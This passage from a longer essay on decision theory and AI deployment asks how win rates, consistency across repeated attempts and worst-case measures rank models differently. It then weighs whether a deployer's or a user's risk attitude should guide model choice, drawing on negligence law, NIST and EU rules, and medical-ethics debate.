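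A win rate differs from expected utility because it measures how often one model outscores another, but not by how much. Suppose Model A always scores 70, and another model scores 71 in 90% of cases and 0 in the rest. The other model wins 90% of the time, but its average score is only 63.9, so both a risk-neutral hospital and a cautious one would choose Model A.

Flan-T5 may be a case of the same kind. Any model that second-order dominated Flan-T5 would also have an average score at least as high. The relaxed tests don't guarantee this, because they rank models by how close they come to dominating one another. Still, Flan-T5's fall can't be attributed to risk attitude alone, because the study's win-rate ranking was not a ranking by average score.

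### Average success and repeated success

Most tests of AI models mark each answer right or wrong. These marks can't reveal a conflict between risk attitudes over a single case, because with only two possible results, the model with the higher success rate first-order dominates the other, so every chooser should prefer it. Risk attitudes can matter only if results come in more than two grades or if someone cares about several cases together.

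Researchers have recently begun to measure the second of these by giving a model the same task many times. A model that solves the task with probability p succeeds on all k attempts with probability pᵏ. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, this is the task's REU score under the risk function r(p) = pᵏ. When k is 4, the worse half of cases gets 15 times the weight of the better half, well above Buchak's suggested limit of about five. When k is 20, the ratio is over a million. A business that isn't risk-averse might still use such a score if a job were worthless to it unless every attempt succeeded.

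*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The test has 544 prompts in 136 groups of four close variants, and 18 models attempted each prompt six times. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. The estimated chance of getting a whole group right, with four attempts at each of its four variants, averaged 86% for those five.

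The models ranked in almost the same order on a single try as on consistency. GPT-6.1 Sol led Gemini 4 Carbon on a single try, 96.1% to 95.6%, but trailed it on consistency, 79.1% to 80.5%. GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 4 Argon also swapped places. Both differences are far smaller than the margins of error, which are about 6 or 7 points on the consistency score. The gaps between models changed more. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 on consistency. A deployer who cares about consistency would usually pick the same model as one who cares about the average, but might pay much more for it.

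The results were different for business tasks. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) had 18 models attempt 507 tasks 20 times each. The tasks included changing bookings, paying refunds and updating insurance claims for a simulated customer, and an attempt passed only if it left the company's records exactly right. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 65.4% of attempts and GPT-6 Astra in 58.3%. Yet GPT-6 Astra had an estimated 46.9% chance of succeeding 20 times in a row on a task, against 30.6% for GPT-5.4, and the confidence intervals for those two figures are far apart. Claude Opus 5 ranked first on both measures, while GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on average success and second on repeated success.

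GPT-6 Astra tended to get the same result each time it tried a given task. It solved 231 tasks on all 20 attempts and 147 on none, while GPT-5.4 solved 128 on all 20 and 45 on none. Suppose each task belongs to a customer who keeps coming back with the same request. With GPT-6 Astra, 46% of customers always get what they need and 29% never do. With GPT-5.4, most customers get what they need only some of the time.

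Two cautious deployers could therefore choose differently, as with Models B and C. A deployer who wants every repeat to succeed would choose GPT-6 Astra, while one who worries about the worst-served 29% of customers would choose GPT-5.4, because GPT-6 Astra fails those customers every time.

Some consistency scores don't measure risk aversion. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models and found that smaller ones were often at least as consistent as larger ones. If a model solves a task a share p of the time, their score for consistent outcomes is (2p − 1)². A model that fails all five attempts scores a perfect 1, while one that succeeds on two of the five scores 0.04. The score is independent of accuracy, as the researchers intended, but no one who prefers success to failure would rank models by it alone.

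The strongest models sometimes hardly differ in consistency. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), 19 models attempted 467 tasks five times each, using long chains of requests to other software. For frontier models, the share of tasks solved all five times was only 1.8 to 3.8 points below the average success rate. The two measures could therefore rank a pair of frontier models differently only if their averages were within 2 points of each other, while chance alone would spread the scores of 19 equally good models over about 7 points. The gap for the small model gpt-5.4-mini was 26.3 points, so it could easily solve fewer tasks all five times than a model with a much lower average.

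The score a tester counts as a pass can matter more than any of this. *Claw-Eval* (2026) gives each attempt a graded score and ranks agents by how many tasks they pass on all three trials. Raising the pass mark from 0.75 to 0.80 leaves the ranking almost unchanged, but raising it to 0.90 reverses the order of roughly one pair in eight. Two hospitals with the same risk attitude could therefore rank models differently because they disagree about which results are good enough.

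### How few cases make up a tail

An average draws on every case in a test, while a tail measure depends on a small fraction of them. With 901 prompts, the worst 5% contains about 45 and the worst 1% only 9. For Llama 3.1 405B, Abhishek and colleagues give an interval that extends about 7% either side of the estimate for mean harm and about 20% for the worst 5%.

A larger test would help, but it might need many more prompts. The tail scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro differ by 0.28. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, the margin of error on that difference is about 0.58. Shrinking that margin below 0.28 would take about four times as many prompts, or 3,800.

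Rarer failures are even harder to measure. A model that fails disastrously in one case in 1,000 has a 41% chance of getting through 901 cases without a disaster. A standard statistical test would need about 23,500 cases per model to have an 80% chance of distinguishing that model from one that fails twice as often. The absence of severe under-triage across 26 emergencies in Zhou and Li's triage test is still compatible with a true rate as high as 11%.

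Resampling the same prompts thousands of times can't solve this, because no resample will contain a worse failure than the worst one already observed. Abhishek and colleagues also collected only one answer to each prompt, so their intervals leave out the variation between repeated answers to the same prompt.

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) describes the usual way to estimate the chance of at least one success in k attempts, which is to average over every possible set of k observed attempts. Kelly and colleagues estimate the chance that all k succeed in the same way. If a model fails one of six attempts at a prompt, its estimated chance of four straight successes falls from 100% to 33%.

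If k equals the number of attempts, a single failure makes the estimate zero. Li and colleagues avoid this by raising the observed success rate to the power of 20, so a task solved 19 times out of 20 scores 0.36. Their method keeps more information but tends to overstate the chance of an unbroken run of successes.

The choice of test cases also matters. Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that had made at least one model in an earlier panel fail, and they note that the result is not a uniform sample of everyday queries. The worst 5% of a test full of difficult prompts therefore differs from the worst 5% of what a hospital's patients will type. A deployer using a tail measure needs test cases that resemble its own, and many more of them than it would need to compare averages.

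### When the order is likely to change

The measures most often rank two models differently when their averages are close. A model with a worse average tends to be worse throughout the distribution, so a tail measure can reverse the order only if the difference in the tails outweighs the gap in averages. The table below counts the reversals in three of the tests, among all pairs of models and among neighbours (models adjacent in the ranking by average).

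| Test | Average measure | Cautious measure | All pairs reversed | Neighbours reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abhishek and colleagues | Mean harm | Mean harm in the worst 5% | 1 of 55 | 1 of 10 |
| Kelly and colleagues | Success on one try | Success on all 16 tries | 2 of 153 | 2 of 17 |
| Li and colleagues | Success on one try | Success on all 20 tries | 12 of 153 | 5 of 17 |

The last column is more relevant to most deployers. A hospital, for example, would choose among models with similar averages, not between models as far apart as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.1 405B are on the harm scores above. Models with similar averages are also the most likely to change places when the measure changes. Reversals can also happen across a wide gap, as in Li and colleagues' results. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 32.1% of attempts and Qwen3.8-27B in 51.7%, but Claude Opus 4.6 had the higher estimated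 chance of 20 straight successes (15.5% versus 10.9%), although the intervals overlap.

The measures are also likely to disagree when one model is more helpful and another more cautious. Suppose a helpful model gives advice worth 90 in 97% of cases and disastrous advice worth 0 in the other 3%. A cautious model declines to advise in 20% of cases, which is worth 50 because the patient must call a nurse, and gives advice worth 90 in the rest. The helpful model has the higher average overall, 87.3 against 82, but the cautious model has the higher average in the worst 5% of cases, 50 against 36. A risk-averse hospital that uses r(p) = p² would still choose the helpful model, which scores 84.7 against 75.6.

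A test that scored only harm would not reveal this conflict, because the cautious model does less harm both on average and in the tail. That may be one reason Abhishek and colleagues found so few reversals. How to score a refusal also depends on the task. Kelly and colleagues count refusals as failures because their questions are harmless. When they counted refusals, cut-off answers and technical errors as correct, three pairs of neighbouring models swapped places on the consistency score. In medicine, declining to act can itself be a severe error, as Wu and colleagues found with omissions.

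Rare, severe failures could produce the sharpest disagreements, but they are the hardest to observe. Pass-or-fail scoring doesn't distinguish them from milder failures. Li and colleagues' scores, for example, count a refund paid to the wrong customer the same as one never paid. When they checked what had gone wrong in failed attempts by 12 of their models, they found that 43% of those attempts had made some unintended change to the company's records.

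Rabanser and colleagues weight breaches of the rules by severity, giving a minor breach 0.25 and a severe one 1. Their safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a breach and the average weight of breaches. A model with minor breaches in 4% of tasks and a model with severe breaches in 1% both score 0.99. A risk-neutral hospital that accepted those weights would be indifferent between them, while a risk-averse one would prefer the first. Rabanser and colleagues recognise that averages can hide severe breaches, so they keep safety out of their overall reliability score and treat any decline in safety as a separate constraint. But their safety results come from 26 customer-service tasks, each attempted five times, so a model that committed a severe breach once in 1,000 attempts would probably have shown none.

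## The case for the deployer's risk attitude

When two models perform similarly on average but have different worst cases, the choice between them depends on somebody's risk attitude. The simplest proposal is that a hospital should use its own, since it chooses the model and has to defend that choice afterwards. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Alignment of AI Systems' Risk Attitudes, and Four Real-Life Examples*, an article for the US National Academy of Engineering, offers some support for this. She argues that people can generally check the facts an AI system supplies, but no risk attitude is "right", so the relevant one depends on the decision and on who makes it.

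Paté-Cornell gives the example of a military commander whose AI system directs drones. She holds that the commander must be able to stop an attack according to their own preferences and risk attitude, even though many other people would bear the consequences. A hospital choosing a triage model also decides for other people. But Paté-Cornell concludes that AI systems should match the user's risk attitude whenever feasible, and she asks designers of driverless cars to account for the attitudes of their expected customers. Her argument therefore supports using the deployer's risk attitude only if choosing the model is properly the deployer's decision.

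### From making the choice to using one's own attitude

The authority to make a choice doesn't automatically include a right to follow one's own risk attitude. A trustee decides how to invest a child's inheritance, but few people would want the trustee's own appetite for risk to guide the investments. The argument that the hospital knows the setting best has the same problem. The hospital knows how long the queue is, how many nurses can check the model's advice and what happens to patients sent home in error. It can use this knowledge to estimate the value and probability of each outcome, but not to decide how much extra weight the worst outcomes should get.

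Accountability is a better argument. In a case that Clatterbuck and colleagues describe, Air Canada's chatbot promised a customer a bereavement refund that company policy did not allow. A Canadian tribunal held the airline to the promise, finding that it had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate. If a deployer must pay when a gamble goes wrong, it seems fair for it to have a say in how big a gamble to take. Clatterbuck and colleagues reason similarly about developers, who share responsibility for what their AI agents do. They find it "exceedingly plausible" that an agent's design should respect the developer's risk attitude, though alongside the user's.

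They also point out that deferring to users is itself a gamble, since it may satisfy users better but may also help reckless ones hurt people. Even cautious users can endanger others. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a passenger so averse to being late that their driverless car goes 30 miles an hour over the speed limit. Before deferring to anyone, a deployer has to decide whether the benefits are worth such risks, which requires a risk attitude. Someone who believes that one attitude is correct for all choices on behalf of others could apply it here too. But the argument is a problem for anyone who thinks the deployer's attitude should never count.

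If rationality permits several risk attitudes, a hospital that uses its own does nothing irrational. It must use some attitude, and its patients do not agree on one. On the permissive view, these reasons justify the hospital in using its own attitude, provided that attitude is within reasonable bounds and the hospital counts everyone's losses.

### Who sets the limit under current rules

Current AI governance mostly lets organisations decide how much risk is acceptable, though the organisation is often the developer rather than the deployer. The clearest example that includes deployers is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) says the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance". NIST advises organisations to follow any existing rules for their sector and, where none exist, to define a reasonable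 tolerance themselves. But it also advises them to stop developing or deploying a system that poses unacceptable risks, such as catastrophic ones, until they can manage those risks.

A risk tolerance is a limit on how much risk to accept. It isn't quite the same as a risk attitude, because it also reflects how bad the organisation thinks each outcome is. But an organisation that sets such a limit has to decide, explicitly or not, how much weight to give its worst cases.

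The practices listed in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) follow the same approach. An organisation determines and documents its risk tolerance, its executives take responsibility for decisions about risk, and it shows before deployment that the remaining risk is within that tolerance. NIST also wants organisations to collect feedback from outsiders, but it recommends consulting users and affected communities about assessments only "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance". The organisation's tolerance therefore helps determine how much it hears from the people at risk.

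NIST's framework, which is being revised, defines risk tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear risk in pursuit of its objectives, but acknowledges that the risk left after precautions directly affects users and communities. If a hospital sends a heart attack patient home because of a triage model's error, the hospital may be sued, but the patient suffers the physical harm.

In the European Union, the developer makes the main decision. Article 9 of the AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, requires developers of high-risk systems to reduce risks until what remains "is judged to be acceptable". It doesn't specify who judges this or how cautious they should be. Developers must also test their systems against thresholds they set beforehand, consider effects on children and other vulnerable groups, and give deployers information about the system. A hospital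 would then choose among models whose developers had already judged the remaining risk acceptable.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment postponed them until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) takes a similar approach to the most capable models. Developers who sign it define and justify their own criteria for accepting large-scale risks, allow a safety margin, and proceed only if they find the risks acceptable.

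A drawback of letting developers follow their own risk attitudes is that a cautious developer can hold back only its own models. If several developers could release a similarly dangerous model, the public would be exposed to the danger as soon as the least cautious one did so.

### What a duty of care rules out

The law of negligence helps specify what it means for a deployer's risk attitude to be reasonable. Clatterbuck and colleagues start from *Donoghue v Stevenson*, a founding British case which held that people must take reasonable care to avoid foreseeable injury to anyone their actions closely and directly affect. They apply this principle to developers of AI agents, but a hospital choosing a triage model is in a similar position.

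They distinguish negligence from recklessness by what the person knows. A driver who has never had her brakes checked is negligent, while one who knowingly drives with bad brakes is reckless. They argue that to avoid negligence, developers must extensively test their systems, including versions with different levels of risk aversion, before deployment and make the results available to users. By the same standard, a hospital that never checked how its model handles emergencies would be negligent. If it found that the model often missed them and took no precautions, it would be reckless.

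This leaves a wide range of attitudes open. Clatterbuck and colleagues give no general threshold for recklessness, because what counts as reckless depends on the stakes and the setting. They compare this to speeding, where 30 miles an hour over the limit is reckless but 15 is harder to classify. They also ask whether a developer could responsibly offer an AI financial assistant that might put all of a client's money into lottery tickets, even if the client chose that assistant from a menu.

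The duty of care could count against using the deployer's attitude. If a person's risk attitude helps determine which gambles are in her interest, an AI agent harms her by taking one she would have rejected, even if it pays off. Reasonable care would then include finding out what risks she accepts. But if harm means only losing something like health or money, or being exposed to danger, the duty doesn't require finding this out.

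Often a developer or deployer can't find out the risk attitudes of the people affected, or those people disagree. In such cases, Buchak advises defaulting to the most cautious reasonable attitude. Her example is a carpool driver who finds that the rear seatbelts are broken. The driver would need everyone's permission to drive them without seatbelts, but she wouldn't need permission to have the seatbelts fixed and make them late, even if they would all have preferred to go without.

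Clatterbuck and colleagues reply that people also lose something from too much caution. If a financial planner is more cautious than a client, the client loses a chance of higher returns and has grounds for complaint. They argue that treating this loss as less serious than a loss of savings already assumes a strong kind of risk aversion. Whether a developer defaults to caution at all therefore depends partly on the developer's own risk attitude.

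The seatbelt example is also weaker evidence for risk aversion than it seems. A risk-neutral driver would fix the seatbelts too if she thought a small chance of death was worse than a short delay. The example suggests that people need permission to expose others to serious danger, but that is a different principle from giving extra weight to the worst outcomes of every choice.

### When the deployer can lose only its own money

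The argument so far rests on the assumption that the deployer cares about everything that might happen to other people. A company that keeps its profits but can't lose more than it owns has a reason to ignore some of those effects. Suppose a company with $2 million of its own money runs a triage service and can use either of two models. The steady model earns it $1 million a year and harms nobody. The bold model earns $1.5 million a year, but has a 5% chance of causing an accident that does $40 million of harm to other people. If that happens, a court takes everything the company has.

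| Result ($ million) | Probability | Harm to others | Company's final wealth | Harm left uncompensated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady model | 100% | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Bold model, no accident | 95% | 0 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Bold model, accident | 5% | 40 | 0 | 36.5 |

The bold model leaves the company with an average of 0.95 × 3.5 = $3.325 million, compared with $3 million for the steady one. But if we include the harm to others, the bold model produces an average loss of $0.5 million (1.5 − 0.05 × 40), while the steady model produces a gain of $1 million. On average, switching to the bold model gains the company $0.325 million and loses other people $1.825 million, which nobody repays.

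Risk aversion doesn't solve this. With the risk function r(p) = p², the bold model is worth 0.95² × 3.5 = $3.16 million to the company, still more than the steady one. Even with an exponent of 2.5, close to Buchak's suggested limit, the company would choose the bold model. A worse accident wouldn't change that choice either, because the company would still lose only $3.5 million if the harm were $400 million.

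The company would choose the steady model if it applied the same risk attitude to everyone's gains and losses. The bold model would then produce a loss of $38.5 million in 5% of cases and a gain of $1.5 million in the rest. With r(p) = p², that is worth −38.5 + 0.95² × 40 = −$2.4 million, far less than the steady model. The company chose badly because it left most of the harm out of its calculation, not because of its risk attitude. The case for the deployer's risk attitude fails for any deployer that makes the same omission.

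### Whether liability or insurance repairs this

The company in the example is already fully liable by law. Doubling the damages would make no difference, because it couldn't pay them. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. One remedy is to require deployers to hold more capital. If the company were risk-neutral, it would switch to the steady model once it had more than $8.5 million in capital, even though an accident with the bold model would still leave victims about $30 million short.

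Liability may also fall on someone other than the organisation that took the risk. In 2018 a self-driving car that Uber was testing struck and killed a pedestrian. Clatterbuck and colleagues report that Uber had disabled an automatic braking system that would probably have prevented the crash. The car alerted its test driver, Rafaela Vasquez, 0.2 seconds before impact. Federal investigators concluded that the probable cause was that she was distracted by a phone, though the head of their agency also criticised Uber's safety culture. A whistleblower described Uber as "very clever about liability as opposed to being smart about responsibility". Prosecutors charged only Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to a lesser offence.

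Deployers can also use disclaimers to avoid liability. Clatterbuck and colleagues think Air Canada could probably have avoided paying the refund by warning customers that its chatbot might be wrong. They add that such warnings make customers lose trust in a company. A deployer therefore risks its reputation as well as its capital, but this matters mainly if it expects to stay in business and customers can trace the harm to its model.

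Compulsory insurance works better, provided the insurer can tell the models apart. Cover for the full $40 million would cost at least 0.05 × $40 million = $2 million a year with the bold model. The company would then lose $0.5 million a year by using that model, so it would choose the steady one.

But if the insurer charges the same premium for either model, insurance makes the problem worse. The bold model earns the company an extra $0.5 million whatever happens, because the insurer pays for any accident. Even a risk-neutral company with $10 million, which would have chosen the steady model without insurance, chooses the bold one. The insurer could make the company pay the first part of any claim, but that part would have to exceed $10 million to change a risk-neutral company's choice, and the original company could pay only $3.5 million.

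Insurers need to measure rare failures accurately, which can take tens of thousands of test cases per model. An insurer may charge more than the average loss if many customers use the same model, because a single fault could produce claims from all of them at once. That price would make the deployer's choice of model reflect the insurer's caution as well as its own. No payout can restore a life, so even perfect insurance would not show that the people at risk had been treated fairly.

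### What people do when they choose for others

Whether deployers can be trusted to use their own risk attitude depends partly on how people behave when a choice affects someone else. Pavel Atanasov pooled 28 results from 18 studies, with 4,784 participants, comparing the risky choices people make for themselves with those they make for others. According to his abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *We are more risk-averse for other people*, people were slightly more cautious for others, by 0.15 standard deviations. This means the average person choosing for someone else is more cautious than about 56% of people choosing for themselves. The difference was larger, at 0.33 standard deviations, when losses were possible, and was not significant when the choices involved only gains.

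A larger analysis, *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2019), combined 49 studies with 7,576 participants and found no overall difference between the risks people take for others and for themselves. The estimated average difference was 0.009 standard deviations, but the difference varied by kind of decision. People were more cautious for others in medical choices, by 0.27 standard deviations, and took more risk for others in choices about relationships, by 0.55. They were also more cautious for others in choices about losses. Only four of the medical results involved strangers, the closest match to a hospital's patients. The average for those four was similar in size but uncertain enough that there may be no difference.

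An average near zero could also result from changes in opposite directions. *Risk Preferences in Surrogate Decision Making* reports an experiment with real outcomes in which risk-averse participants took more risks for a stranger than for themselves, while risk-seeking participants took fewer. Neither group made this adjustment for friends.

Holding people accountable seems to make them more careful, which supports part of the deployer's case. Batteux and colleagues cite an investment experiment in which people took more risks for others than for themselves, until the researchers made them accountable for the results. But they also cite evidence that doctors choose more conservatively for patients than for themselves because they fear legal consequences. Atanasov suggests that people choosing for others try to avoid blame for losses more than they seek credit for gains. A hospital is more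 likely to be sued over a missed emergency than over the longer queue that false alarms cause. If it chooses a model with lawsuits in mind, it will protect patients with emergencies at the expense of those waiting in the queue.

Most of these experiments used students or members of the public. *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing* (Mayiwar, 2025) reports four experiments with 1,337 people working in Norway, including financial advisers, local government leaders and hospital leaders. Each participant chose between a safe and a risky option in an imagined decision about pensions, layoffs or pay, either for themselves or for a client or colleague. On a nine-point scale of preference for the risky option, the hospital leaders averaged 4.28 for themselves and 4.27 for a colleague. None of the four experiments found a significant difference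 on this scale between choices for oneself and choices for others. The financial advisers chose the risky option less often for clients than for themselves, but only in an analysis that Mayiwar had not planned in advance.

These experiments could easily have missed an effect as small as Atanasov's average. They also tested individuals who kept none of the gains, so they can't show how a company would behave if it profited from the bold model. At most, they suggest that people don't become reckless merely because someone else bears the risk.

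The way Mayiwar described the options affected participants' preferences more consistently than who would bear the results. In all four experiments, participants leaned further towards the risky option when he presented the outcomes as losses rather than gains. The shift was small, at 0.3 to 0.4 points on the scale, but it complicates the proposal that a hospital should follow its own risk attitude, because the attitude it shows may depend on whether a vendor reports emergencies caught or emergencies missed. The hospital could guard against this by choosing its risk function before it looks at any vendor's results.

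## The case for the user's risk attitude

A hospital that follows its own risk attitude decides how much weight to give its patients' worst outcomes, even though the patients live with those outcomes. Since informed consent became standard in the 20th century, most ethicists have held that doctors should accept the patient's view of how bad a side effect or a disability would be. The case for the user's risk attitude extends this principle. If it is paternalistic to overrule a patient about how bad an outcome would be, it seems just as paternalistic to overrule her about how much weight to give the risk of it.

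### From outcomes to risks

*Patients, doctors and risk attitudes* (Makins, 2023) develops the argument with two invented diseases. A doctor doesn't know whether a patient has examplitis, which is mostly harmless, or caseopathy, which is severe and disabling. A treatment cures caseopathy, does nothing for examplitis, and has unpleasant side effects for everyone. Withholding it is riskier, because that leads to the best result if the patient has examplitis and the worst if the patient has caseopathy. The right choice may therefore depend on somebody's risk attitude.

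Makins begins with two reasons for doctors to defer to patients' preferences about outcomes. The first is autonomy. A doctor who has to decide for a patient can still respect her right to run her own life by approximating the decision she would have made. The second is beneficence, the duty to promote her well-being. Some philosophers think well-being consists in having one's preferences satisfied, while others think a person's preferences are only good evidence of what benefits her, because she is usually the best judge of it. On both views, a doctor who wants to benefit a patient should be guided by her preferences.

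Both reasons apply to risk attitudes as well as to outcomes. The patient's own decision would have depended partly on her risk attitude, so a doctor who ignores that attitude will not approximate her decision. People also have preferences about the risks they run, and Makins sees no reason to treat these differently from their preferences about outcomes.

The two coffee drinkers described earlier give a strong reason to defer to the user's risk attitude. Both choose one cup over a coin flip between none and two, the first because she can't tolerate a second cup and the other because she won't risk going without. A waiter who deferred to customers about outcomes but not about risks would bring the first customer one cup but flip a coin to decide whether the second got none or two. The second customer would have good reason to complain. The waiter would also have to find out why each customer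 wanted one cup before he knew whether to respect her choice.

When doctors don't defer to their patients' risk attitudes, patients get whatever attitude the doctor applies. *Comparing GPs’ risk attitudes for their own health and for their patients’* (Nebout, Cavillon and Ventelou, 2018) reports a telephone survey of 1,568 French general practitioners. On an 11-point scale, the doctors were markedly less willing to take risks with their patients' health than with their own. A patient as willing to take risks as her doctor might therefore get more cautious treatment than either of them would choose for themselves.

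Some theorists think risk aversion of this kind is irrational. People may make healthcare choices for themselves that others consider irrational, but Makins doesn't claim to have shown that a doctor should make such choices on their behalf. Zhou (2026) goes further in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Others*, a Princeton thesis that covers therapeutic uses of AI, arguing that deference is the only appropriate response when patients' risk attitudes are known. When they are unknown, Zhou allows that other approaches, including caution, may be right.

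### People who dislike their own risk attitude

Buchak's account of risk attitudes creates a difficulty for this argument. She thinks a risk function represents a way of organising means to one's ends, rather than a belief or a desire. As Makins points out, some people decide by listing pros and cons and others go by instinct, and nobody expects a doctor to imitate these habits. If a risk attitude is such a habit, a duty to respect patients' values may not cover it.

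He also describes a patient who always plays it safe but wishes she didn't, because she knows she misses out on benefits. Another patient is a habitual gambler who considers himself foolhardy. A doctor who copied their attitudes would make choices that are bad by the patients' own standards.

Makins therefore amends the principle to say that doctors should defer to the risk attitude a patient endorses on reflection, even if she usually displays a different one. This answers both objections, since people can have desires about their habits even if the habits aren't desires. He argues that the amendment also fits the original reasons for deference. Many philosophers think that autonomy means acting on the desires one endorses rather than the strongest ones. And a cigarette may not be good for a smoker who is trying to quit, even if he badly wants it.

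The *Journal of Medical Ethics* published eleven replies to Makins, several of which focus on the amendment. Liam Francis Ryan and Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby object that doctors can't easily discover or verify what patients think of their own risk attitudes. They also ask where the process stops, since a patient might endorse her caution but wish that she didn't. Their most serious objection is that few people reflect on their risk attitudes. If only endorsed attitudes count as autonomous, doctors will rarely have an attitude to defer to, and the amended principle becomes more paternalistic than it looks. A hospital could avoid much of this problem by assuming that patients endorse their risk attitudes unless they indicate otherwise.

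That assumption won't settle every case. Jared Smith replies with the example of people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, many of whom think their own behaviour is excessive. The amendment seems to imply that doctors should disregard these patients' caution, but Smith argues that recent research makes it less clear how far their risk attitudes are irrational.

Other critics object to deference itself. Narcyz Ghinea thinks doctors should let patients' preferences guide them but should not try to decide as if they were the patient, partly because there may be an objective standard of health that preferences can contradict. Wellesley and Tumilty (2023), in *Autonomy requires more curiosity and less deference to risk*, worry that deferring to a risk attitude can reduce curiosity about what a patient wants, especially in mental health care. This gives a triage assistant a good reason to ask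 the man with the chest pain some questions instead of relying on a number in his file.

Abeezar Sarela's reply points out that doctors must decide which treatments are reasonable to offer before a patient can choose among them. Among those treatments, British law already gives some weight to the patient's attitude. According to *Ten years on*, a review of the law on informed consent, doctors deciding which risks are important enough to discuss may consider whether the particular patient is willing to run them. One of its examples is a mother who accepts the added risks of a vaginal birth because she values it so much. Her choice may reflect only those values, so the example doesn't show that courts defer to risk attitudes as distinct from values.

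### An agent that stands in for its user, or a tool

Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two ways an AI agent might serve its user. A "proxy agent" stands in for the user and should take the risks she would. An "off-the-shelf tool" has a risk attitude that its developer has fixed or tightly limited, and the user exercises control by choosing which tool to use. An assistant that sends emails and arranges meetings in the user's name should be a proxy, because other people will treat its actions as hers.

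They consider lawyers and personal assistants to be representatives of this kind, but not doctors or travel agents. By that analogy, a triage assistant would be a tool rather than a representative. This seems to conflict with Makins, who thinks doctors should defer to their patients' risk attitudes, but a patient who can choose between a cautious tool and a bold one still applies her own.

They model such a choice on the menu of funds in an American retirement plan. They reproduce a table from the broker Charles Schwab that compares a conservative portfolio, with 30% in stocks, and an aggressive one, with 80%. From 1970 to 2014, the conservative portfolio would have returned 8.1% a year with a maximum loss of 14%, and the aggressive one 10.0% a year with a maximum loss of 44.4%. Investors choose between them, but experts still limit the options by leaving out a portfolio made up entirely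 of stocks.

US rules also require these plans to publish each fund's returns over one, five and ten years in a form that makes comparison easy. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that the developer of a range of travel assistants could similarly report how often each one misses flights and how long its users wait in airports.

A developer could also choose an intermediate design, such as an agent that matches its user's risk attitude unless that attitude is reckless, or one that starts from a default and moves only partway towards the user's attitude. Clatterbuck and colleagues favour tools overall, partly because they doubt that anyone can measure a user's attitude precisely enough to build a good proxy, and partly because developers can rule out reckless settings.

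### Why a company might let users choose the setting

Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, makes a political argument for adjustable settings. Reasonable people disagree about many of the trade-offs that AI agents will face. Under the ideal of liberal neutrality, technology companies and governments should not impose one answer on everyone. Settings that users can adjust avoid this by letting each person decide within her own sphere. Thoma argues that if agents act on behalf of individual users, those users should at least be able to make them risk-averse.

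This argument requires only the premise that reasonable people differ about risk. Unlike Makins's argument, it doesn't depend on a theory of well-being or on whether risk attitudes are desires. Thoma also considers an argument from responsibility. If users will get the blame for what their agents do, it seems unfair to give them agents whose choices they could neither control nor justify from their own point of view. But this second argument assumes that only users could plausibly be responsible, which many philosophers dispute.

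The complaint about paternalism also assumes that the choice is the user's to make, since, as Thoma notes, imposing a choice on someone is paternalistic only if it was legitimately theirs. The man with the chest pain has a strong claim to decide whether to go to hospital, but a much weaker claim to decide which software the hospital buys. Yet the two decisions are hard to separate, because a model's advice to stay at home already reflects a choice, made on his behalf, about how to weigh the risks.

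Individual settings can also leave every user worse off. Thoma cites Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller, who point out that each owner of a self-driving car might choose a selfish setting even though all owners would prefer that everyone chose a more altruistic one. Triage could have the same problem. Suppose 100 patients use an assistant, and a very cautious setting is worth 5 points to each patient who chooses it. Each patient's choice of that setting leads to extra hospital visits, which lengthen the queue and take 0.1 points from each of the other 99 patients. Every patient gains by choosing the cautious setting, but if all of them choose it, each gains 5 points and loses 9.9. They would all do better under a shared, less cautious setting. Thoma observes that a common rule that everyone has reason to accept is also compatible with liberal neutrality.

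### Dividing users between Models A and B

Where users don't affect one another, deference gives a simple rule for choosing between Models A and B. Model A always scores 70, while Model B scores 80 in 90% of cases and 10 in the rest. For a user whose risk function is r(p) = pᵏ, Model B is worth

10 + 0.9ᵏ × 70

This is more than 70 when k is below about 1.46, the crossover point given earlier. Users with a lower k should get B and the rest should get A. At the crossover point, a user gives the worse half of cases about 1.76 times as much weight as the better half. Buchak's suggested limit for this ratio is about five, so reasonable people fall on both sides of the crossover point.

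| User's k | Value of A | Value of B | Preferred model | Loss from getting the other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 73.0 | B | 3.0 |
| 1.2 | 70 | 71.7 | B | 1.7 |
| 1.4 | 70 | 70.4 | B | 0.4 |
| 1.5 | 70 | 69.8 | A | 0.2 |
| 2 | 70 | 66.7 | A | 3.3 |
| 2.5 | 70 | 63.8 | A | 6.2 |

The hospital can give every user the model she prefers if it offers both, but it must overrule somebody if it has to pick one. By their own reckoning, a risk-neutral user would be 3 points worse off with A than with B, and a user with k = 2 would be about 3.3 points worse off with B than with A. The principle of deferring to each user doesn't settle which of them should lose out, so the case for the user's attitude is much stronger when the hospital can offer a choice.

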